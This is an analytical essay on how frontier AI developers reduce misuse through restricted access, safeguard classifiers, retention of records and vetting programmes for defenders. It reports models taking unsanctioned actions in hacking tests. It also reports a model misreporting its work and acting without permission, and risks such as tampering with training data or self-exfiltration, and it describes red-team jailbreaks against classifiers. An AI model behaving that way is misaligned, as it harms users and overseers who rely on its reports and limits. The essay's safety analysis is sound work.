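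Vetting customers would not have prevented these incidents. The people running the tests did not want to attack anyone, and the internal research model was not on sale. The AI Security Institute, a government body as likely as any user to pass an identity check, had similar trouble when it deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during its hacking tests, 17 of them by Anthropic's models, mainly Mythos 5.

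The models were running without the usual safeguards against hacking because the tests were meant to measure their full abilities. Anthropic later checked the three incidents from July and found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked all of them.

Approved users of Mythos 5 lacked that protection. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that Mythos 5 ran without hacking safeguards for its partners too, and said it was preparing safety practices for them. In this respect, the public was better protected from the model's own misconduct than approved users were.

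### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest with users about what it had done. It was also more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

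Mythos Preview at least misbehaved less often than the model before it. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the rate of bad behaviour seems to have risen along with the ability to do damage.

OpenAI dropped the release and turned to improving the safety of later models, rather than offering the model to a short list of vetted companies as Anthropic had done in April. That was sensible, because vetting users doesn't prevent this kind of fault. If a vetted hospital asks a model to back up its patient records before a software update, and the model falsely reports that it has done so, the hospital could lose the records despite its good intentions.

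*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She also insisted that OpenAI was committed to making the model safe both in its own testing and in users' hands. Cancelling a release addresses only the risk from users, not the risk during the company's testing.

### Keeping a model inside the company

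The strictest way to restrict access is to allow no outside users. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that people at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. According to more than two dozen sources, many employees no longer believed their companies could release their strongest models safely. Some people wanted to stop training new models altogether.

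OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes how it uses models itself.

Anthropic's April risk report covers only harm that could arise from using Mythos Preview inside Anthropic, because the limited release had made outside use a minor concern. Its rating of "very low, but higher than for previous models" therefore describes the risk left after Anthropic had limited which customers could use the model. Turning away the remaining customers would not have lowered that risk.

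A model's misbehavior could also be especially harmful inside an AI company. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to deliberately do poor work on safety research, plant weaknesses in the company's code, tamper with the training data for later models, or copy itself to outside computers. But a model that did tamper with training data could pass its faults on to its successors, which would be harder to fix than a mistake in a customer's spreadsheet.

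Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was already making heavy internal use of an unreleased model, which it called Model 2, for work such as coding and generating data. The company described the model as one of many exploratory versions that it never intends to release.

Keeping a model internal for a while lets the developer find faults before customers do. In February Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from most of its own staff for a 24-hour alignment review, which it had never done before. The reviewers found no evidence of hidden goals and recommended going ahead. They missed the most worrying behaviour, which emerged only when staff used the model under monitoring. Anthropic then changed the training, and the final version behaved better, but staff had already been working with a riskier model than they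 realised.

### Claims that a restriction can support

Restricting access can support a claim that few people can misuse a model, if the vetting works. It can also support a claim that the model's own mistakes will do less total harm outside the company. For that, the developer has to show that approved users give the model less work, and that the work isn't so delicate that each mistake does much more harm. If the developer also claims that approved users supervise the model closely, it needs to require this and check that they do.

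Approving a user doesn't change the model, so restricting access isn't evidence that the model behaves as intended. It also isn't evidence that the model is safe to use inside the company that built it. Those claims need evidence from testing and monitoring, and the events of the summer give some reason to be cautious even with that evidence.

Anthropic seems to have understood that approving users for Mythos Preview didn't make the model safe for them. In April, it urged those users not to deploy the model anywhere its reckless actions could cause hard-to-reverse harm.

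## How do safeguards on the model reduce misuse?

Anthropic doesn't ask ordinary Fable 5 customers what they want the model for, so it has to prevent misuse by limiting what the model will do for anyone. Suppose a developer at a small online shop wants to convince her manager that the checkout page is insecure, and asks Fable 5 to write a program that breaks into it. She has the right to test the page, but a thief could make the same request.

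### From request to fallback

Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests, but it also relies heavily on classifiers, which check the developer's request in two stages. First, a small program called a probe screens all traffic and flags anything that looks related to hacking. It does this by reading the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. A separate language model then examines each flagged exchange, and the system combines the two verdicts to decide whether to block it, according to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1.

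The classifiers check the model's answers as well as the requests. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article about the later model Claude Opus 5, says Opus 5's checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and connected tools. If Fable's checks work the same way, which seems likely, an old security report in the developer's project folder could trigger a block even if she never mentioned hacking.

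After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published the four categories of hacking request that its classifiers are meant to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a water supply | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a system by breaking into it | Block everything for now |
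| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share |
| Benign use | Debugging, repairing known flaws, studying for a certificate | Allow everything |

The developer's request falls into the second category. Security professionals write exploits every day, and their work is legitimate because of who they are and whose permission they have. The classifiers can't establish either, so Anthropic plans to block these requests until it has better ways to limit them to people it trusts.

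Opus 4.8 then answers in Fable 5's place, and the developer sees a notice saying which model replied. She can click a thumbs-down button if she thinks the block was a mistake. When such a request comes from a company that has connected its own software to Fable 5, the system blocks it and returns the general reason, but no other model answers unless the company has set up a fallback, according to Anthropic (2026).

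After a fallback, the developer may still get some help with her program, because Opus 4.8 has looser hacking safeguards. But the fallback limits her to help that anyone could get from Opus 4.8 before Fable 5 existed, which is why Anthropic argues that it adds no danger.

The weaker model determines how low that limit is. Since August, biology requests have gone to the newer Opus 5, while hacking requests still go to Opus 4.8. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 turned known Firefox crashes into working exploits in about 9% of attempts, and Opus 5 did so in 52%. Anthropic has probably kept the older model for hacking requests because of this difference.

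Other classifiers cover biology, chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers). Anthropic worries that someone could copy the model's abilities this way and release them without safeguards. Another classifier covers the development of frontier AI models, and for the first two days after launch it limited the model's help without notifying the user.

Telling users about a block also lets attackers learn which requests set off the classifiers. Anthropic said that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so it has to make them broader, and they then catch more harmless requests.

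### The safety margin

Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and sometimes let harmful ones through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the company blocks on purpose, so that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Many British shops use a similar margin when selling alcohol. The legal age is 18, but they ask customers who look under 25 for proof of age. Staff sometimes misjudge a customer's age by a few years, and the gap between 18 and 25 prevents most of those mistakes from leading to an underage sale.

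The margin also protects against some jailbreaks. The classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, so an attacker who gets slightly past them may only get answers to those.

In an invented example, 100 out of a million requests are harmful. Without a margin, the classifiers catch 95 of the harmful requests and also block 1,000 harmless ones. With a wide margin, they catch 99 but block 20,000 harmless ones. The margin stops four more harmful requests but also blocks 19,000 more harmless ones. That trade-off is worth making if the worst outcome is a biological weapon, but not if it is a defaced website.

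Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger safety margin than any of its earlier models, and said it knew users would find this frustrating. A shop's age check is less frustrating because a 24-year-old can show a driving licence. A legitimate Fable 5 user can't prove who they are unless Anthropic offers a way to do so.

### The launch tests

In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards against hacking. It then reported that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours.

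Most of the attacks behind the 1,000-hour figure were on Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. Anthropic says in the system card that it ran two competitions with the security company Gray Swan. In the public one, contestants attacked Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. They made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimated at roughly 1,000 hours of effort, or just over half a minute per attempt. Two contestants found jailbreaks that worked, each on only one of the simpler tasks. The private competition used Fable 5 but drew only 2,000 submissions, none of them successful.

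Contestants also couldn't fully automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block. The bounty is therefore decent evidence that a casual attacker would fail, but weaker evidence that a patient attacker with good software would.

Anthropic addressed part of that gap with an automated test that gave an attacking program up to 400 turns per run and let it rewind whenever the safeguards blocked it. The program got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic chose tasks its older models could usually do, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. The company didn't consider the 5% a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. But the result comes from a single attacking program, and human experts may do better.

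An outside partner tested Fable 5 with single requests, such as for help planning an attack. The model complied with none of the harmful ones, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The test didn't measure how well the safeguards would work against a new technique, or during a long task in which each step looks fairly innocent.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested both. Within a few hours, its staff developed a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but they couldn't reliably get it to finish a long one. The institute was still working on the attack when Anthropic released the model. It warned that its testers needed time to adapt their methods, so the hours they spent don't measure how strong the safeguards are.

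The partner's perfect score and the institute's quick success are compatible because Fable 5's safeguards stopped the techniques already in circulation, but not a new one from experts. Another outside firm, Trajectory Labs, needed five days to adapt an earlier jailbreak to the launch safeguards. It then used the adapted jailbreak, which also wasn't universal, to get a protected version of Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in Firefox.

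In its system card, Anthropic says it expects the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". In June, the company predicted many minor jailbreaks and some harmful but narrow ones. It hopes that it and its partners will find the serious ones first. Manufacturers rate some safes in a similar way, by how many minutes they resist a skilled burglar with power tools, and the owner relies on an alarm to bring help within that time.

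### Why Anthropic keeps records for 30 days

Anthropic monitors for misuse, which requires records. Since 9 June, the company has by default kept all requests to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the models' answers, for 30 days. This includes the developer's question about her checkout page.

A classifier may miss an attack that someone spreads over many requests. According to The Stack, Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, said that unusual activity is much easier to detect over hours or days. Anthropic also uses the records it keeps to study new jailbreaks and to find harmless requests that it blocked by mistake. It says that it doesn't train models on these records, that it logs every time a person looks at them, and that it deletes them after 30 days in almost all cases.

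The rule changed nothing for people on consumer plans, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. It affected businesses whose contracts promised that Anthropic would store nothing. A hospital or bank may have good reasons to want that promise, but had to give it up to use Fable 5.

In September Anthropic announced a compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had developed with more than 100 customers. The records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, and Anthropic's automated systems check them there. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that, by default, the customer's own staff do any human review. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but customers who store the records themselves pay their cloud provider for the storage.

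Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn. Until the system is ready for them, eligible customers can use Fable with no stored records, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* confirms that this still applies to the newest version. So Anthropic is doing without some of the monitoring it treated as necessary in June. The risk is probably small, because these are established businesses and the classifiers still check every request. The exemption suggests that the June rule was stricter than safety required for at least some customers.

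### The cost to honest users

Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback, but this average doesn't show whether fallbacks are concentrated in one group of users. If biologists accounted for 3% of sessions and the classifiers diverted every one of those sessions, the overall figure could still be only 3%, and most other users would hardly notice. The figure also counts correct and mistaken fallbacks together.

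Much of the disruption from the safeguards fell on biologists. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but it was no longer sure this was enough. In one test, Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and did better than specialised models. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore diverted most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, and later said the alternative was to delay the whole release by weeks or months.

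Some users found the results absurd. The blogger thezvi complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that he couldn't ask Fable 5 about its own system card. But he defended the policy because without the safeguards there would have been no Fable 5, and everyone would have had only Opus 4.8. His defense is reasonable for a novelist whose question about poison goes to the weaker model once a month, but it is weak for a virologist, who got almost nothing from the release.

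In late June, after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass the safeguards, Anthropic trained a stricter hacking classifier that also blocked harmless coding and debugging more often.

Anthropic reduced fallbacks in biology first. On 7 August, its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that had cut them by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier. People could now ask Fable 5 to explain a blood test or help them revise for a biology exam.

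Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, because harmless and harmful work in these fields can look alike. For example, scientists have to grow a germ to make a live vaccine against it. The 85% therefore describes the experience of patients and students much better than that of drug developers.

Safeguards against hacking followed on 1 September with Fable 5.1. Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives, meaning harmless requests that the classifiers block. In the same announcement, it said that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. These are different measures, because an intervention can also be a correct block.

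Part of the reduction in interventions came from a change in the rules, which would have lowered the number even if the classifiers were no more accurate. Anthropic now lets Fable 5.1 search source code, the text that programmers write, for flaws. It still doesn't let the model search compiled programs, the machine-readable versions that companies ship to customers. Defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't, so the distinction favours defenders.

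The rule change seems reasonable. In one test without safeguards, Mythos 5.1 found a way to crash 78.7% of its targets and Opus 5 found a way to crash 79.4%. A crash is a sign that the model has found a flaw. Anthropic already let the public use Opus 5 to search source code. Mythos 5.1 was better than Opus 5 at turning flaws into exploits, but Fable 5.1 still sends requests for exploits to Opus 4.8.

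Fable 5.1 blocked more defensive coding than Opus 5 because Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for the more capable model. Fable 5.2 has much the same arrangement. Anthropic says "many queries" about biology and cybersecurity still go to weaker models, and it directs professionals whose work this disrupts to its verification programmes.

### How many harmful requests get through?

If Anthropic's classifiers trigger 85% less often, they may have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or they may just have become less sensitive. To know which, we need to know how many harmful requests they miss.

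When Anthropic announced the August update, it said it had checked that the new biology classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it didn't say how often. "Generally" could mean 99.9% of the time or 90%, and the difference matters a great deal for biological weapons.

In June, Anthropic asked the model to build exploits for known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of the 410 runs, but took 27 turns on average, so a block can come well after the work has started.

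In September Anthropic also tested the classifiers on a collection of harmful hacking examples and reported that Fable 5.1's classifiers caught essentially all of them. Fable 5.1 was about as hard for Anthropic's automated attacker to break as Fable 5, so the looser rules don't seem to have weakened the safeguards much. Outside testers reached similar conclusions. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 without getting a complete working exploit from that model alone. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful information on two, both dual-use.

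Anthropic published a kind of miss rate for hacking, and it was close to zero. But Anthropic chose the examples, so they mostly represent kinds of misuse it had already thought of. None of these results shows how many harmful requests get through in everyday use.

It is hard to know how many harmful requests Anthropic's classifiers miss, because a miss triggers no alert. Anthropic could estimate the number by rechecking a random sample of the requests that the classifiers let through more carefully. It already does something similar for false positives, using a language model to grade samples of real traffic. Harmful requests are rare, so the sample would have to be very large, but the 30 days of records contain plenty of requests to sample.

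### OpenAI's default safeguards

OpenAI protects its current leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, with a similar mix of trained refusals and monitoring. OpenAI is also more cautious with accounts that look risky, so an ordinary customer's history can affect the answers, whereas Anthropic's classifiers concentrate on the exchange itself.

The two companies now set nearly the same limits on help with hacking. Both companies' leading models would probably help the shop developer find the flaw in her checkout page but refuse to write the program that breaks in.

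Comparing the strength of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards is harder. GPT-6 Astra let through 8.5% of OpenAI's hacking jailbreaks, while Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of its tasks against Fable 5. These figures aren't directly comparable because OpenAI counted the model's refusals before its classifiers and monitoring could act, while Anthropic tested the model and its classifiers together. The companies also used different tasks.

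Both companies also want to monitor what customers do across many requests. The Stack reported that OpenAI introduced a policy in August similar to the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards that Anthropic introduced a month later.

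## How do controls on users reduce misuse?

The shop developer who wants to break into her own checkout page can show the AI company who she is and what her job involves. The company can then let its model help her with work it would refuse to do for strangers, and the company knows whom to pursue if she lied.

Banks check a customer's identity when she opens an account, then watch the account for signs of money laundering. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes using the same approach against biological threats. It argues that both steps are needed, because identity checks alone miss a customer who starts misusing the service after joining, and monitoring alone can detect misuse but can't establish who was responsible.

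### Joining OpenAI's programme

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) launched the company's programme for security workers as a pilot on 5 February 2026. By April the company hoped to reach thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, according to Botcrawl, a security website. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products, and has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and the more permissive Daybreak Red.

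If the shop developer applies as an individual, she must be at least 18 and can normally apply only for Blue. If her employer applies, any employee can start the form, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. OpenAI may ask what security work the applicant does, what they want the model for and which account they will use, and may ask for proof of their identity. It then considers their identity, the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen security more widely.

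The last of these makes the process more selective than an ordinary licence. A driving examiner doesn't consider whether another driver is needed, but OpenAI can give two equally honest applicants different levels of access because one protects more people. OpenAI also warns customers that buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

Approved users have to protect their accounts. it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* reported that hardware security keys would be required for all Daybreak accounts from 1 September. A hardware key is a small device that signs in only to the genuine website, so a criminal who steals a password through a fake page still can't get in.

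After approval, an administrator must still switch on access for particular staff or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, users must then turn it on themselves, because the setting is off by default. If the administrator gives access only to staff who need it, someone who steals a login from the marketing department gets only the ordinary model.

### What each level did in May

In May the programme had three levels. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Approved defenders got GPT-5.5 with looser safeguards, and a smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows the differences with two related requests, each answered at two neighbouring levels.

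One request was for a program that exploits a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Defenders write such programs to check that a repair has worked. Standard GPT-5.5 either stopped the chat with a warning or declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

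The follow-up request was to use the exploit on a live website. This time GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined and offered to help check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to attack the site and used it to break into a local test server.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, and didn't intend it to be much better at hacking. The top two access levels therefore differed more in what they permitted than in skill.

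The request to attack the live site included a web address but no evidence that the user had permission. OpenAI said its safeguards still stopped approved users from attacking other people's systems, but they can do that reliably only if they can identify the target's owner. Otherwise, OpenAI depends on having chosen honest users.

### How the levels stand now

OpenAI introduced Blue and Red in August. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that Blue gave access to GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level guardrails against hacking, while OpenAI described Blue's safeguards as tailored to authorised defensive work. Both could be accurate if OpenAI removed the system-level guardrails but kept the model's trained refusals.

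By the end of November a user's access depended on the model as well as the tier, as OpenAI set out in its rules.

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
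| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Blue approval has become less useful as the models have improved. In August it gave an independent researcher looser safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading model. She still has them on that model, but on GPT-6.2 Astra her security questions now face the same safeguards as anyone else's. To get looser safeguards there, she would need Red approval, which OpenAI reserves for organisations, with a few exceptions. OpenAI probably made this change because it rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical.

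GPT-6 Cyber has the tightest controls. An organisation that already has Red must apply again for this model, and OpenAI verifies its security arrangements before granting access. If the organisation connects its own software to the model, requests must also come from an internet address on an approved list, so stolen login details alone aren't enough to use the model this way.

### Permitted uses, monitoring and removal

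Daybreak users may work only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. They also agree to a policy that forbids dual-use work that is malicious, unauthorized or beyond what was authorized. They can't resell their access or build it into a product for customers. OpenAI monitors use continuously, according to it-daily. Approval for Daybreak doesn't entitle users to zero data retention.

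OpenAI doesn't explain on its Daybreak help page what would lead it to remove an approved user. Under its own programme, Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and it lists serving outside customers without approval as grounds for removal.

### Anthropic's two programmes

Before October, the Cyber Verification Program gave vetted security teams looser safeguards, but on models less capable than Mythos, the model Project Glasswing's members used. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced that all three new tiers would include Mythos.

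| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No standard limit |
| Red Team Access | Breaking into systems with permission, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Testing power grids, flight systems or payments between banks, with permission | Organisations | Up to 25 |

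Anthropic may ask individuals for a live selfie as well as photo ID. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number.

Red Team Access requires much more. A company with its own testing team must name the team and its leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also show that it takes security seriously, for example with a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year, and give evidence of skill, such as professional qualifications or published research.

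Besides passing the usual checks, a specialist testing firm needs only one credential in its own name, and credit for recently finding a catalogued software flaw is enough. Such credit is better evidence of skill than of honesty, and it will probably become weaker evidence as AI makes flaws easier to find.

Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Applicants must show that they are authorized to test such systems and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify a company, because Anthropic considers Defense Access sufficient for most infrastructure companies.

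Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, but says high demand is slowing its decisions. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reported that, under the earlier version of the programme, Anthropic approved one researcher about three hours after its safeguards blocked them. An outsider can't tell from one quick approval how careful the check was, and would need to know how many applicants Anthropic rejects and how many approved users it later removes.

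All three tiers relax only the safeguards against hacking. A penetration tester (someone paid to break into systems with permission) who asks Mythos about biological viruses is still subject to the biology safeguards.

The Life Sciences Verification Program does the reverse by giving professional researchers a version of Mythos whose biology safeguards suit research and development, with all other safeguards still in place. Anthropic set up the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by 1 September. At that point Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organisations, though Anthropic said it was working to admit more in the US and abroad.

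The September announcement identifies the intended users as life sciences professionals, but doesn't specify what proof they need. *Know Your Scientist* suggests building on the checks that research institutions already make when they hire and train staff and review experiments for safety and ethics, which would avoid much duplicated work. But a safety committee approves a planned experiment and doesn't review every question a scientist asks along the way, so the paper also proposes screening the AI's answers and looking for suspicious patterns of use.

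Keeping the two programmes separate limits the damage from a mistake in either one. A hospital pharmacist, for example, has a key to the medicine cupboard but not to the payroll office, so someone who steals that key can't use it to get into the payroll office.

Anthropic is more willing than OpenAI to loosen safeguards for individuals. A bug hunter who works alone can use Defense Access to get Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 with looser safeguards against hacking, but would normally get OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra only with the standard ones.

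### Deciding who gets what

Both companies practise differential access, which means giving different users different levels of ability, usually to favour defenders over attackers. A developer can promote access, manage it or deny it by default.

Promoting access means opening an ability to everyone, or encouraging defenders to use it by giving them free credits or early versions. This suits abilities that add little danger, such as those that free models already have. Managing access means vetting people and sorting them into tiers. Denying by default means admitting only a few defenders. It suits a model that could give an ordinary criminal the hacking power of a state. Even then, the developer should try to help some defenders, because shutting them all out would leave them unprepared if attackers stole the model or built a similar one.

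The controls a model needs depend mainly on its capability. The developer can compare the model's skills with those of people, from a technical person with no security training to a well-funded government hacking unit. If the model is better at some kinds of hacking than others, the developer goes by the kind it is best at. For example, a model that writes clumsy scam emails but finds security flaws as well as a government expert needs controls suited to that level of skill. Safeguards can limit the abilities users can access enough to allow a wider release, as with Fable.

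The developer then considers each defender's maturity and importance. Maturity covers how well an organisation protects itself and whether its staff could use the model well. Importance depends on how much harm a successful attack on the organisation would cause.

Many people depend on Microsoft's systems and it has the skill to use the model, so it should be among the first to get access. A small water company is important too, but its security department may be one overworked person, so it needs support, or a security firm that uses the model on its behalf. An independent researcher comes after these two. Few people depend on her own computers, but she has the skill to find flaws that affect millions. A corner shop with no security staff can use the public version.

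In April, Anthropic started close to denying access by default, admitting about fifty organisations, and it has since moved to managed access. Its models became better at hacking over the same period, but defenders had used those months to repair flaws, and Anthropic had built safeguards it could adjust for each tier. OpenAI, by contrast, tightened access for individuals by restricting what Blue approval covers.

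The framework lists what to weigh but sets no cut-offs, so it doesn't settle which company is right about individuals. Under it, the organisations that are the most important defenders have the strongest claim to a powerful model, but attackers also most want to steal their accounts.

### Stolen and shared accounts

A thief who takes over an approved account can do whatever its owner could. Hardware keys make accounts harder to take over when people sign in by hand. But software often connects with an API key, a long password that programmers sometimes accidentally publish in their code.

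Anthropic therefore requires Defense Access organisations to replace these keys at least every seven days, and will ban long-lived keys from 15 December. Seven days is still a long time, because GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed less than a day to break into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network.

Anthropic said in an earlier document on its safeguards that it has also paid outside firms to search black markets and public forums for leaked login details. That can catch a thief who tries to sell an account, but not one who quietly uses it.

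For some of the security rules, Anthropic relies on an organisation's own statement that it complies. Applicants for Red Team Access attest that they use company-controlled devices, limit outgoing network connections and run background checks on staff. Anthropic can enforce some other rules itself. For example, a workspace in its developer console stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements.

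A more ordinary problem is that approval can cover too many people. When Anthropic approves a business on its Team plan, the looser safeguards apply to every user, and the administrator can't limit these safeguards to the security staff. At a design agency with one security specialist and nineteen other employees, those nineteen would have access they don't need. Larger businesses can avoid this on the Enterprise plan by assigning access by role.

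Anthropic limits the number of users in the two higher tiers. If an organisation that connects through the console exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until it complies. But the limit applies to accounts, so colleagues could get around it by sharing a login.

### Dishonest insiders and contractors

A dishonest employee can pass an identity check because he is who he claims to be. Background checks may reveal a past conviction, but they can't predict what someone will do after being sacked. For this kind of misuse, companies have to rely mostly on monitoring.

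Monitoring is hardest in the tiers with the most access. If a customer who usually asks for recipes suddenly asks for ten exploits, something is probably wrong, but the same request is routine for a penetration tester. Relaxing the safeguards makes monitoring harder still, because requests that would have been flagged in the public version are now permitted. Verifying identity still helps, since people are less likely to commit a crime under their own names, and investigators know where to start if they do.

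Contractors are hard to classify as insiders or outsiders. Anthropic verifies an organisation and the person who applies on its behalf. The organisation's administrator can then add colleagues without a new application. For the two higher tiers, these colleagues must belong to the team in the original application, and if a company relies on outside testers, the testing firm is supposed to submit its own application.

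Those rules are sensible, but how well they work depends largely on the administrator. If a company gives a freelancer a staff email address and adds him to the team, Anthropic may have no easy way to know that he also works for someone else.

### Access through other companies

Many organisations would rather hire a security firm than run a hacking model themselves. OpenAI's ordinary Daybreak rules forbid approved users from passing access on to customers, but OpenAI has a separate partner programme for firms that want to use the models in their products and services. Its members include Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike. Partners have direct access to the models, but their customers don't automatically get it.

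Anthropic limits how much control a security firm's customers can have over Claude. A firm can apply to use Claude on a customer's behalf if its own staff run the model and review the results before handing them over. It can also apply to sell a defensive product that uses Claude, provided customers can't instruct the model or see its unedited answers. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own instructions, because those customers would be using the model without having passed Anthropic's checks.

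These rules keep strangers away from the model but not necessarily from its results. A fraudster could pose as the owner of a rival's website and hire a reputable firm to test it. Security firms faced this trick long before AI, and a careful firm asks for proof that the customer can authorise the test. Anthropic and OpenAI have to trust their partners to keep asking for this proof, even when a model lets those partners take on far more customers.

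Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service through which businesses use many companies' models, doesn't yet support human review of Anthropic's automated misuse warnings. Anthropic therefore limits the Cyber Verification Program there to customers exempt from its data storage rules. Oddly, the only approved users on Bedrock are those whose records Anthropic doesn't keep. The likely justification is that Anthropic had already decided to trust these businesses when it exempted them.

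### Approved users who go too far

An approved user can also start with permitted work and then go beyond it. A tester who has permission to attack a company's website might find a way into its payroll system and carry on out of curiosity, even though the identity check had worked. Similarly, some doctors who had enrolled to prescribe fast-acting fentanyl gave it to the wrong patients.

To reduce misuse, Anthropic requires that someone approve each test in advance, but organisations confirm this when they apply, before anyone knows what the later tests will be. A stronger check would link permission to the target. Anthropic already asks customers who apply through a cloud provider to run a command that proves they administer the account. It could ask for similar proof before a model attacks a website, such as a code that the owner places on the site.

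This would suit the shop developer, who could add the code to her checkout page in a minute. Bug hunters would need another arrangement, because they often test systems whose owners they have never met. Companies that run bug bounties usually publish a list of the systems people may attack, so Anthropic could check the target against that list instead.

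## How do safeguards and user controls divide the work?

Vetting keeps some malicious people out, and safeguards frustrate some of those who get in. A simple formula combines the two:

Expected added harm = users × malicious share × chance of passing vetting × chance of getting past safeguards × uplift × loss

"Expected" harm weights each possible loss by its probability, so a 1 in 100 chance of losing £1 million counts as £10,000. The formula covers one tier of access over one year and leaves out harm that the model causes without being instructed to.

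| Factor | Meaning | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | People who use the tier or, if it has vetting, apply for it | Limits on who may apply |
| Malicious share | The fraction of those people who want to cause harm | Making people apply under their real names |
| Chance of passing vetting | The fraction of malicious applicants who get in (1 if there is no vetting) | Identity checks, proof of security work |
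| Chance of getting past safeguards | The fraction of malicious users who get the harmful help they want | Trained refusals, classifiers, monitoring, bans |
| Uplift | How much that help raises an attack's chance of success | Withholding some abilities, such as biology in a hacking tier |
| Loss | The average cost of a successful attack | Mostly other people's work, such as repairing flaws and keeping backups |

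Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the total. A developer therefore doesn't need every protection to be strong in every tier. In each tier, it can work on whichever factor is easiest to reduce.

### Ten million customers and ten thousand applicants

Suppose a developer offers one model in two tiers. All the figures in this example are invented.

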